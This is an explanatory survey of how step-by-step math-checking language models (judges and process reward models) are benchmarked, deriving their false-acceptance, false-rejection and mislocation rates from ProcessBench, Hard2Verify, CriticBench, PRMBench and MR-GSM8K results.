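# False-positive and false-negative rates of language models that check mathematics step by step

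## What these benchmarks ask a language model to do

In automated checking, a language model reads a mathematical solution, usually written by another model, and decides whether it is correct. Developers use such checks to reward good reasoning during training, when a model makes far more attempts than people could read, and to pick the best of several attempts at a problem. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking as a growing bottleneck now that AI systems write long proofs, including solutions to open problems. Any model that does this checking is called a "judge". To measure how often judges err, researchers build benchmarks, which are collections of solutions whose mistakes are already known.

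Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, print a short example. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution that goes as follows, with the steps numbered from 0:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
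- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is wrong because the solution's formula lacks a minus sign, which turns a value near −0.88 into one near +0.88. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the correct answer, n = 152.

A judge can fail on this solution by passing step 2, which is a false acceptance, or by flagging a sound step, such as the subtraction in step 1, which is a false rejection of that step. A judge that names step 1 as the first error correctly classifies the solution as flawed but puts the error in the wrong place, which is called mislocation. If someone corrected step 2 and every later step that depends on it, any objection to the result would be a false rejection of the whole solution. Many papers treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false acceptance is a false positive and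 a false rejection is a false negative.

### What a step is

In practice a step is whatever text lies between two separators. Zheng and colleagues found that some models started a new line after every small move while others put several deductions in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to put breaks back at logical points without changing the words. It altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead prompted the models that wrote the solutions to mark off each step. Steps in the solutions that *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses can be very short. One reads, in full, "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines."

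The average solution has 7.1 steps in ProcessBench, 9.3 in Hard2Verify and 13.4 in PRMBench. The same error rate per step therefore leads to more mistakes per solution in benchmarks with longer solutions. A judge that misjudged one step in twenty would make about one mistake for every three solutions in ProcessBench and about two for every three in PRMBench.

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical errors, logical errors, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues hold steps to the standard of a competition proof, so a step that invokes a theorem fails unless the theorem's conditions hold and the solution applies it properly. Song and colleagues include redundant and circular steps among the faults a judge should detect, although a redundant step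 can be true. A judge that checks only whether each step is true would accept such a step, and the benchmark would count this as a false acceptance.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Comparing the final answer with a known one takes much less work than reading every line, and developers grade models this way on many problems, but it can pass a badly wrong solution. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes, another makes one every 9, and the model must find how long they take to make 10 between them. The correct choice is C, 36 minutes. The model's solution arrives at 120 minutes and gives the answer as "C) 120". A program that compared letters marked it correct, while GPT-4 and a human reviewer both marked it wrong.

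Solutions can also reach the right answer through wrong steps outside multiple choice, and this happens more often on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues asked experts to look for wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. The experts found one in 3.5% of such solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. A judge that checked only final answers would accept all of these flawed solutions.

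A broken argument sometimes arrives at the right number because two mistakes cancel. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) points to another route, in which the model already has the answer and jumps to it when the derivation fails. In the experiment behind this claim, models had to answer without any working. Correct answers still appeared among their top candidates, especially for problems where the written solution had made such a jump. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, since the answers included integers from 0 to 999 and algebraic expressions.

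### How a judge reaches a verdict

Judges come in two main designs. A critic model is a general language model prompted to review a solution in writing. In ProcessBench, the prompt contains the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and the critic must end with the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds none. Zheng and colleagues reproduce what one critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote about the cosine solution. It approved paragraphs 0 and 1, questioned paragraph 2, and tested the formula on θ = 30°. Since cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is +√3/2, the formula had to be false, and the critic answered 2. It also said that cos θ = cos(360° − θ) expresses a symmetry about 360°, but the symmetry is about 180°. This mistake did not affect its score, because the benchmark scores only the final number and not the explanation.

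A process reward model (PRM) gives each step of a solution a score or a correct/incorrect prediction, usually without writing a review. To build one, developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, and train it on solutions whose steps are labeled. Researchers turn scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold. They count every step above it as correct and treat the first step below it as the PRM's candidate for the first error, so how strict a PRM appears depends partly on the threshold they choose.

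It also depends on the training labels. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. Developers have trained several PRMs on it, and Song and colleagues took the starting material for PRMBench from it.

Human labels are expensive, so the makers of other PRMs have estimated them. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM, was trained on labels based on how often a step leads to the correct final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right. The objection matters on hard problems, where many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step.

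The two designs have since become less distinct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a verifier that learns from step labels, as a PRM does, but writes out its reasoning before labeling the steps.

### Three questions

Benchmarks put three different questions to these judges:

1. Is the whole solution correct?
2. Which step, if any, is the first error?
3. Is each step correct?

For the cosine solution, the right answers to the three questions are "no", "step 2", and a list that begins "correct, correct, wrong". A judge that mistakenly objected to step 0 would still get the first question right but would get the second wrong. The third question is the most demanding, and a full list of step verdicts also answers the other two. The first "wrong" in the list is the first error, and a list with no "wrong" means the solution is correct. Pandit and colleagues use this rule to get verdicts on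 whole solutions without a separate prompt. It is a particular problem for long solutions, because falsely rejecting any one step of a correct proof means rejecting the whole proof.

The four benchmarks with the most usable figures also differ in nearly every other respect. CriticBench covers common sense, coding and other kinds of reasoning as well as mathematics, but only its mathematical part is relevant here.

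| | CriticBench | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2024, Lin and colleagues | December 2024, Zheng and colleagues | January 2025, Song and colleagues | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues |
| Problems | GSM8K, MATH, AQuA, TabMWP | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | MATH, through PRM800K | 80 recent competition problems, including IMO and Putnam |
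| Who wrote the solutions | Eight GPT, LLaMA and Vicuna models | Twelve open Qwen and LLaMA models | Mostly GPT-4o, rewriting correct PRM800K solutions | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Errors | Natural | Natural | Inserted | Natural |
| Who labelled them | Answer matching and GPT-4, with human review of disagreements | Human experts | GPT-4o's edits, with a human check of 10% of items | Human experts |
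| Size | 1,304 mathematical solutions (3,825 in all) | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions, 83,456 step labels | 200 solutions, 1,860 step labels |
| Question | Whole solution | First error | Each step | All three |

Song and colleagues began with correct solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a chosen type of fault, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. This method produces thousands of labelled mistakes with little effort. Pandit and colleagues doubt that such mistakes resemble the ones models make unprompted, so they collected only errors that models made while trying to solve the problem. These errors are more realistic, but experts have to find them, and their limited time keeps the collection small.

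### The disputed steps after a first error

Step 3 of the cosine solution is correct in itself, since cosine is an even function and cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. But the solution should never have arrived at −28°. Researchers have handled such steps in at least five ways when assigning verdicts.

One way to handle the steps after the first error is to leave them out. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does valid algebra with the wrong value. They consider the correctness of that algebra debatable, so they ask only for the first error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for proofs, disregards a judge's assessment of any steps after the first fatal error, meaning the first one that breaks the proof as a whole. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a dataset that deletes the later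 steps.

Another approach is to label every step after the error as wrong. An early study of PRMs, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), did this because its labels recorded whether the steps *so far* were correct, which could no longer be true after a major mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues follow the same rule. They pair each sentence of a proof with a line in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and once a line fails for a mathematical reason, they count that step and all later ones as incorrect.

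Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues, marks a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. This rules out "error carried forward", the credit school examiners often give for correct work on a wrong intermediate value. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong, though the second addition is fine. A later step that does not depend on the mistake can still be correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also marks steps that build on an error as wrong, but it allows for self-correction by counting a step as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach.

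Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, drop the yes-or-no choice. For each step, they identify the earlier steps it depends on, called its premises, and check the step against those alone. They call a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid but one of its premises is wrong. Step 3 of the cosine solution fits this description well. This treatment seems the most informative because it records both that the step's reasoning is valid and that its starting point is wrong. The four benchmarks in the table have no such label.

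PRMBench labels only the faulty steps as wrong, so steps after an error can still count as correct. In one item, steps 8 to 15 are labeled "wrong" because they work toward a formula for a sum of sines where the problem calls for a product. Step 16, where the solution states that the mistake did not change the answer, is labeled "correct". This pattern appears to be common. On average, the first error comes around step 8 of 13 and a solution has only about two wrong steps, so most steps after the first error count as correct.

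How a benchmark labels the steps after the first error affects error rates a good deal. A judge that rejects every step after the first error would agree with the labels of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues but would make several false rejections per solution on PRMBench. Under the Hard2Verify rule, a judge that misses one early mistake may also accept every step that depends on it, and each of those counts as a further false acceptance. Because of these differences in labelling, when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their own verifier on PRMBench, they did not use the benchmark's standard score and counted only how often the verifier found the first error.

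## How reported scores translate into error rates

Many published scores mix at least two of a judge's three possible errors: false acceptance, false rejection and mislocation.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) gives examples of false acceptance and false rejection by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ProcessBench. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The model repeated the solution's working without redoing the sum and accepted the step. Another solution correctly multiplied 4 yards by 5 yards to get the area of a rectangle, but the model rejected it over which side in the diagram was which.

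Mislocation can happen only when the judge has to name a step, and it always includes a mistake about a single step. A judge that stops too early has falsely rejected a sound step, while one that stops too late has falsely accepted the first error. In the cosine solution, where step 2 is wrong, a judge that names step 1 has falsely rejected step 1, and a judge that names step 3 has falsely accepted step 2.

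### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

For Pandit and colleagues, a false positive is a flawed proof that the judge accepts. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific and logical reasoning, uses the terms the other way around. There, a false positive occurs when the judge flags a step before the first real error, and a false negative occurs when it passes the sound steps and then misses the error. Comparing the two papers' false positive rates would therefore mean comparing leniency in one with excessive strictness in the other. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by calling false acceptances "under-critical" mistakes and false rejections "over-critical" ones.

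The rates also depend on what a paper treats as ground truth. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a manual review of 90 "false negatives" from a 7-billion-parameter judge that scores steps. These were solutions that the judge rejected even though their final answers were right. The review found real errors in 44.4% of the steps the judge had flagged, and those flags would count as correct if measured against expert step labels. A false-rejection rate based only on final answers can therefore be much too high.

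### From accuracies to error rates

ProcessBench reports two figures for each judge. Correct accuracy is the share of fully correct solutions that the judge labels correct. Error accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the first wrong step.

A correct solution has no wrong step to find, so naming any step is a false rejection. As long as the judge gives a readable answer:

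false-rejection rate = 1 − correct accuracy

A flawed solution has more possible outcomes. The judge can name the right step, name a wrong one, pass the whole solution, or produce an answer that the scoring program cannot read. These shares add up to 100%, so:

1 − error accuracy = false acceptances + mislocations + unreadable answers

The left-hand side is therefore only an upper limit on the false-acceptance rate.

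Other papers use the terms "true positive rate" (TPR) and "true negative rate" (TNR). When "correct" is the positive class, TPR is the judge's accuracy on correct items and TNR is its accuracy on flawed ones. The meaning of TNR still depends on the question the judge had to answer.

| Question | 1 − TPR | 1 − TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Is each step correct? | False-rejection rate for steps | False-acceptance rate for steps |
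| Is the whole solution correct? | False-rejection rate for solutions | False-acceptance rate for solutions |
| Which step is the first error? | False-rejection rate for solutions (1 − correct accuracy) | False acceptances and mislocations together (1 − error accuracy) |

Unreadable answers can distort every cell of this table. Zheng and colleagues do not say how they scored such answers, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct probably gave many on GSM8K, the grade-school problems. With one answer per solution, its correct accuracy was 20.2% and its error accuracy was 0.0%. With a majority vote over eight answers, its correct accuracy was 100.0%. If the model had really flagged four-fifths of the correct solutions, it would surely have picked the right step by chance in at least a few of the 207 flawed ones. The vote probably ignored its unreadable answers, which would explain the higher correct accuracy.

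Not every small model gives unreadable replies. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports none from Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-Small-24B in a test on 200 flawed solutions from each ProcessBench subset it covered.

### GPT-5's missing 31 points

GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify show how loose the upper limit can be. Pandit and colleagues used two prompts. When told to label every step, GPT-5 flagged 93.67% of flawed responses and missed 6.33%, counting a response as flagged if any label was "no". When told to name the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in 62.66% of flawed responses. That second score alone would put the upper limit on missed responses at 37.34%.

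Part of the 31-point gap could come from the difference between the two prompts, since the choice of prompt can change how strict a judge is. GPT-5, for example, rejected 14.29% of correct responses when it labeled each step and 21.43% when it named the first error directly.

Other figures in the paper allow a comparison without this difference. Pandit and colleagues also used GPT-5's step labels to find its first "no", and report a balanced accuracy of 76.72. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR. The step labels give a TPR of 85.71, so the TNR must be 2 × 76.72 − 85.71, or about 67.7. With the prompt held fixed, GPT-5 located the first error in 67.7% of the flawed responses and flagged another 26% at the wrong step, for a total of 93.7% flagged.

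The percentages imply that Hard2Verify has 158 flawed responses and 42 correct ones. Of the 158 flawed responses, GPT-5 located the first error in 107, placed it at the wrong step in 41, and accepted 10 as correct.

The same subtraction works for other judges. It is simpler for a PRM, because one set of step scores determines both the verdict on the whole response and the location of the first error.

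| Judge, on flawed Hard2Verify responses | Names the first error | Mislocates it | Accepts the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 34.8% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 3.8% | 12.7% | 83.5% |

The PRM's row covers only 82 flawed responses, apparently because the researchers used half the benchmark to set its threshold, but it is still a useful comparison with Claude Sonnet 4. The two have similar error accuracies, yet Claude accepts nearly twice as large a share of flawed responses. The upper limit on the false-acceptance rate, 1 − error accuracy, is least informative for judges that flag most flawed solutions. For GPT-5 it is 32.3%, about five times the true rate. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which rarely flags anything, it is 96.2%, fairly close to the true rate.

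Rates for steps and rates for solutions can differ just as much. In labeling steps, GPT-5 falsely accepted 21.28% of wrong steps but only 6.33% of flawed responses, because a flawed response contains about five wrong steps on average and GPT-5 has to catch only one of them to reject it. It falsely rejected 5.65% of correct steps and 14.29% of correct responses, since a single mistaken objection is enough to reject a correct response.

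### Splits published elsewhere

Nobody seems to have published a table that divides ProcessBench errors into false acceptances and mislocations. Zhou and colleagues come close by defining "inaccurate step identification" as a separate category and charting how many false acceptances and false rejections Qwen3-8B made on the MATH subset. But they do not tabulate the counts, and their main results use TPR and TNR in the first-error sense.

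Sun and colleagues divide a judge's failures on flawed solutions into cases where it flagged a step too early and cases where it missed the first error, although their published figures are for science and logic problems.

| Judge, on flawed LSR-Ben solutions | Flags a sound step first | Misses the first error | Names it exactly (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning off | 41.7% | 18.1% | 40.2% |
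| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended reasoning off | 24.3% | 24.4% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.5 failed to identify the first error in about 60% of flawed solutions, and in most of those cases it flagged a step before it. Its 1 − error accuracy therefore mostly reflects premature objections rather than leniency. For the PRM, leniency is the larger problem. The "misses" column gives an upper limit on false acceptance, because it includes cases where a judge passed the first error but flagged a later step.

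*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that mislocations are typically near misses, where the judge names a step next to the right one and the mistake might seem harmless. The researchers counted how often models that monitor reasoning named the first error exactly and how often they came within one step of it. Allowing the extra step raised the monitors' average success rate by 11.1 percentage points in one test condition and 13.9 in another. It would have raised the success rate of random guesses by 13.6 and 18.5 points. Because the monitors gained less than random guesses would, their higher scores are no evidence of near misses.

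Some mislocations may also reflect uncertain labels. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the first three experts chose the same step for only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that entered the benchmark, compared with 80.1% agreement on the correct ones. More experts then reviewed the disputed solutions until three gave the same answer. A judge that picks a different step from the label may therefore have a defensible reason, which makes mislocation a less clear-cut failure than accepting a flawed solution as correct.

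### What balanced F1 hides

Most headline scores on these benchmarks combine the two accuracies into one number. Zheng and colleagues use their harmonic mean, where C is correct accuracy and E is error accuracy:

balanced F1 = 2 × C × E ÷ (C + E)

They call it "F1". Pandit and colleagues added "balanced" to distinguish it from the usual F1 score, which combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted items that are correct. CriticBench's F1 and PRMBench's PRMScore use other formulas, so their values can't be compared with balanced F1.

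A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a judge can't score well by being good at only one half of the task. A judge that accepts every correct solution but locates only 10% of errors scores 18.2, whereas the ordinary mean would be 55. But swapping the two accuracies gives the same score, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a judge tends to reject correct solutions or fail to locate errors.

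Two small models on ProcessBench's OlympiadBench subset are an extreme case:

| | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Error accuracy | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Correct accuracy | 10.9% | 91.7% |
| False-rejection rate | 89.1% | 8.3% |
| Upper limit on false acceptance | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Balanced F1 | 14.7 | 14.2 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct appears to flag nearly every solution, so a developer who used it to filter training data would throw away most of the good ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appears to pass nearly every solution, so filtering with it would probably leave most of the bad ones in.

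A second limit on Qwen2-7B-Instruct's false acceptances is much tighter than the 77.6% in the table, which seems to contradict this description of the model. A judge with any skill should accept flawed solutions no more often than correct ones, and all 29 judges that Pandit and colleagues tested meet this condition on whole responses. If Qwen2-7B-Instruct meets it too, it falsely accepts at most 10.9% of flawed solutions. It would then mislocate the error or give an unreadable answer on at least two-thirds of them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the second limit is 91.7%, which adds almost nothing to the first.

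Balanced F1 can also rise while a judge becomes less accurate overall. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) compares ways of using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ProcessBench's GSM8K subset. When the model checked each solution as a whole, its correct accuracy was 98.45% and its error accuracy was 45.89%. With PARC, a method that checks each step against its premises, these changed to 83.94% and 57.97%, and balanced F1 rose from 62.6 to 68.6. The judge located the error in 25 more of the 207 flawed solutions but rejected 28 more of the 193 correct ones, which raised its false-rejection rate from under 2% to 16%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which F1 does not measure.

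Balanced accuracy can be nearly the same for judges that make very different errors. When Pandit and colleagues prompted judges to name the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 52.46 and GPT-4.1 had 52.44. Gemini had a TPR of 52.38 and a TNR of 52.53. GPT-4.1 had a TPR of 92.86 and a TNR of 12.03, so it passed almost every correct response but located very few errors. Balanced F1 separates the two, at 52.46 for Gemini and 21.29 for GPT-4.1, but readers need both TPR and TNR to see which errors each judge makes.

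### What a judge can score without reading

Strategies that ignore the mathematics provide baselines for the reported scores. On whole solutions, a judge that always accepts has a TPR of 100 and a TNR of 0, and one that always rejects has the reverse. Both get a balanced accuracy of 50 and a balanced F1 of 0. A judge that decides by flipping a fair coin gets 50 on both measures. If the judge instead accepts at random with probability p, balanced accuracy stays at 50, but balanced F1 becomes 2p(1 − p), which is highest for a fair coin.

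Scores are lower when the judge must also name the first error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that a judge that always names the same position can locate the first error in at most 19.3% of flawed GSM8K solutions. A judge that flipped a coin to accept or reject each solution, and named the best such position whenever it rejected, would be right on 50% of correct solutions and about 9.7% of flawed ones.

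| Strategy | Whole solution: balanced accuracy | Whole solution: balanced F1 | First error on GSM8K: balanced accuracy | First error on GSM8K: balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Always reject | 50 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 29.8 | 16.2 |

In the first-error task, always accepting scores 20 points higher than coin flipping on balanced accuracy, which is a good reason not to rank judges by that measure alone. On balanced F1, four of the critic models that Zheng and colleagues tested on GSM8K scored below the coin's 16.2: Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

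Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 37.28 on Hard2Verify's first-error task, which is much better than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe this score as far below a random guess because they set the level of random guessing at 50 for balanced F1 and apply it to the first-error task as well. That level is too high for this task, because a guesser would have to name the right step in half of all flawed responses to reach it. Hard2Verify responses have about nine steps, so a judge that flipped a coin to decide whether a response had an error, and then picked a step at random, would score about 10.

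## Verdicts on whole solutions in CriticBench

Three research groups each published a benchmark called CriticBench between October 2023 and February 2024. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest, from Google. Lin and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, built a larger one. In the Google and Tsinghua benchmarks, judges decide only whether a whole response is correct, so neither measures how often a judge places an error at the wrong step.

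The remaining benchmark, by Lan and colleagues (2024), was later renamed *CriticEval*. Its judges grade responses on a scale and write critiques. They are scored on how closely their grades follow human grades and how highly GPT-4 rates their critiques, so the scores don't include rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

The strongest judges in these papers are versions of GPT-4, and their results are now of historical interest. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, rivaled GPT-4-Turbo at checking intermediate reasoning. The earlier papers are still useful for understanding what their scoring methods show and what they hide.

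### An F1 score that rewards rejection

Lin and colleagues drew their questions from 15 datasets in five domains and tested 17 judges, two of them trained specifically to write critiques. In some prompts they asked for a verdict alone, in some they asked for an analysis first, and in some they included worked examples of good checking ("few-shot" prompts).

Their score is an F1, but it differs from balanced F1 in that it treats "wrong" as the positive class and combines two quantities:

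- Recall (R) is the share of wrong responses that the judge flags, so the false-acceptance rate is 1 − R.
- Precision (P) is the share of flagged responses that really are wrong.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Precision depends on how many responses the judge flags in total. If w is the share of responses that are wrong and f is the share that the judge flags, then P = wR ÷ f, and the score becomes:

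F1 = 2wR ÷ (w + f)

Lin and colleagues report that w is 51.63%, but they give f for only one judge. Without f, many pairs of error rates fit the same score. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 69.94 when asked for a verdict alone. It could have reached that score by accepting 46% of wrong responses and rejecting no correct ones, or by accepting no wrong responses and rejecting 92% of correct ones.

A judge that rejects everything has R = 1 and f = 1, so its score is 2 × 0.5163 ÷ 1.5163, or 68.1. Lin and colleagues print a baseline of 50.80, which a judge would get by flipping a fair coin, and use it for most of their comparisons.

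| Judge | Verdict alone | Analysis first | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| Reject everything | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| LLaMA-2-7b chat | 60.47 | 46.81 | 42.31 |
| Fair coin | 50.80 | 50.80 | 50.80 |

GPT-4 clearly beats the reject-everything judge with all three prompts. GPT-3.5 beats it by less than two points with one prompt and loses to it with the other two. None of the other 15 judges reaches 68.1 with any prompt.

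Scoring above a coin flip is weak evidence of skill, because a judge that flags at random scores higher the more responses it flags. A judge that flagged three-quarters of responses at random would score 61.2, slightly more than LLaMA-2-7b chat's best score and the 61.11 of UltraCM-13b, one of the two judges trained to critique.

Later work on critique models has mostly avoided this problem by using balanced F1, which gives a score of zero to a judge that rejects everything. *DeepCritic* (2025) and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) both use it, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* cites the unequal numbers of correct and flawed items as the reason.

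### How rarely Vicuna-13b objected

The one judge whose flagging rates Lin and colleagues publish is Vicuna-13b, a small open chat model. It flagged 22.04% of responses when asked for a verdict alone and 4.8% when asked for an analysis first, although 51.63% were wrong. With f known, the formula gives both error rates:

| Vicuna-13b, all domains | F1 | Flags | False acceptance | False rejection |
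|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 40.99 | 22.04% | 71% | 14% |
| Analysis first | 11.84 | 4.8% | 94% | 3% |

This is early evidence of a judge that flags far too few wrong responses. The prompt matters a lot, since the same model, judging the same responses, missed about seven in ten of the wrong ones with the first prompt and more than nine in ten with the second. Lin and colleagues blame a lack of training in critique. Formatting may have contributed. The second prompt required the analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured data format, and Srivastava and colleagues observed that small models struggle with strict output formats. Both prompts also referred to the response under review as "your previous answer", even though eight different models had written the responses.

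### The mathematical part

The appendix gives separate scores for the mathematical responses, with few-shot prompts. Of these responses, 66.49% are wrong, which raises the score for rejecting every response to 79.9 and the score for guessing by coin flip to 57.08. GPT-4, at 92.55, was the only model above 79.9. Only three others scored above the coin flip: the base version of Mixtral-8×7b, LLaMA-2-70b chat and GPT-3.5.

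Lin and colleagues publish no flagging rates here, but the scores limit what the error rates could be. For a given score, a judge's false-acceptance rate is highest if it rejects no correct responses. The lowest possible rate comes from assuming, as before, that the judge flags wrong responses at least as often as correct ones.

| Judge, mathematics only | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
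|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.55 | 0–14% | at most 32% |
| Mixtral-8×7b | 72.43 | 20–43% | at most 80% |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 66.85 | 33–50% | at most 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.01 | 42–55% | at most 58% |
| Vicuna-13b | 44.39 | 67–71% | at most 33% |
| Phi-2 | 22.55 | 86–87% | at most 14% |

A judge at the low end of its false-acceptance range must be at the high end of its false-rejection range. For weak judges the ranges are narrow. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, must have accepted about 87% of wrong solutions, because no other rate fits such a low score. Vicuna-13b accepted about 70% even with worked examples in the prompt. The F1 score constrains the false-rejection rate much less, especially for judges in the middle of the table.

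GPT-4's score implies that it misjudged between 9% and 11% of the mathematical responses in total. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4 helped to label the data and people reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with answer matching. If a solution reached the right answer through a mistake that GPT-4 overlooked, the solution kept the label "correct", and GPT-4's verdict could then be counted as right if it overlooked the mistake again as a judge.

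Lin and colleagues also conclude that models are better at critiquing mathematics than at solving it, but the averages don't support this. The critique average, 48.29, is an F1 score, while the solving average, 35.09, is the percentage of problems solved. Flipping a coin to judge each solution would give an F1 score of 57.08.

### Google's balanced test and self-critique

Luo and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so a judge that rejects everything can't score well. Their mathematical set, Critic-GSM8K, has 568 of each, all written by Google's PaLM-2 models, and the score is plain accuracy. But judges that accept everything, reject everything or guess all score about 50%, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart.

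The researchers also made the test hard on purpose. They had PaLM-2 answer each GSM8K question 64 times and kept questions on which the correct answer appeared about as often as the most common wrong one. They took the incorrect responses from those that gave this wrong answer. In one example, razors come in packs of four at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The response gets 75 cents per razor because it counts the price of both packs. The second pack is free, so the correct answer is 25 cents.

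On Critic-GSM8K, the pretrained models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing. Only PaLM-2-L, the largest of its family, was clearly better. These results probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary school problems, because the researchers had selected for uncertainty and plausible mistakes. In the rare cases when a model gave no readable verdict, the scoring program recorded "correct", so a formatting failure on a flawed solution counted as a false acceptance.

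Luo and colleagues found that even the strongest models struggle with self-critique, in which a model judges its own answers, but the results differ by subject. On mathematics, larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own work. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, models of every size performed close to chance. The researchers suggest that a model's wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs that also affect its checking, whereas wrong answers in mathematics mostly come from slips in reasoning or calculation that it can catch on review. Larger models were also generally good at judging the answers of smaller ones, whose mistakes tend to be more obvious.

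Judges were less accurate on questions where PaLM-2's answers varied most. This is a problem for self-critique, because a reliable check is most useful on questions that a model answers inconsistently.

An unreliable judge can still be useful. In a second experiment, models answered each GSM8K question 64 times and took a majority vote. When their answers to a question disagreed enough, they first discarded the ones they judged wrong. Compared with voting alone, this raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. A majority vote can be right despite many individual misjudgments, so these gains don't imply low error rates.

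### Both rates in MR-GSM8K

The clearest early figures come from another benchmark, DiagGSM8K, which Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Challenge LLMs to Reason About Reasoning* and later renamed MR-GSM8K. It has 3,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and variations on them, all written by MetaMath-7B, a small model trained for mathematics. Human annotators found 1,427 of the solutions correct and 1,573 flawed. Judges had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it was flawed, name the first wrong step and explain the mistake.

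The paper gives raw counts for each task, so every error rate can be calculated from them by division. The last column shows Lin and colleagues' F1, calculated from the same counts.

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance | Mislocation | Names the first error | F1 on "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0% | 12.7% | 37.5% | 49.8% | 81.1 |
| Claude 2 | 32.6% | 36.0% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 66.1 |
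| GPT-3.5 | 21.2% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 10.1% | 47.0 |
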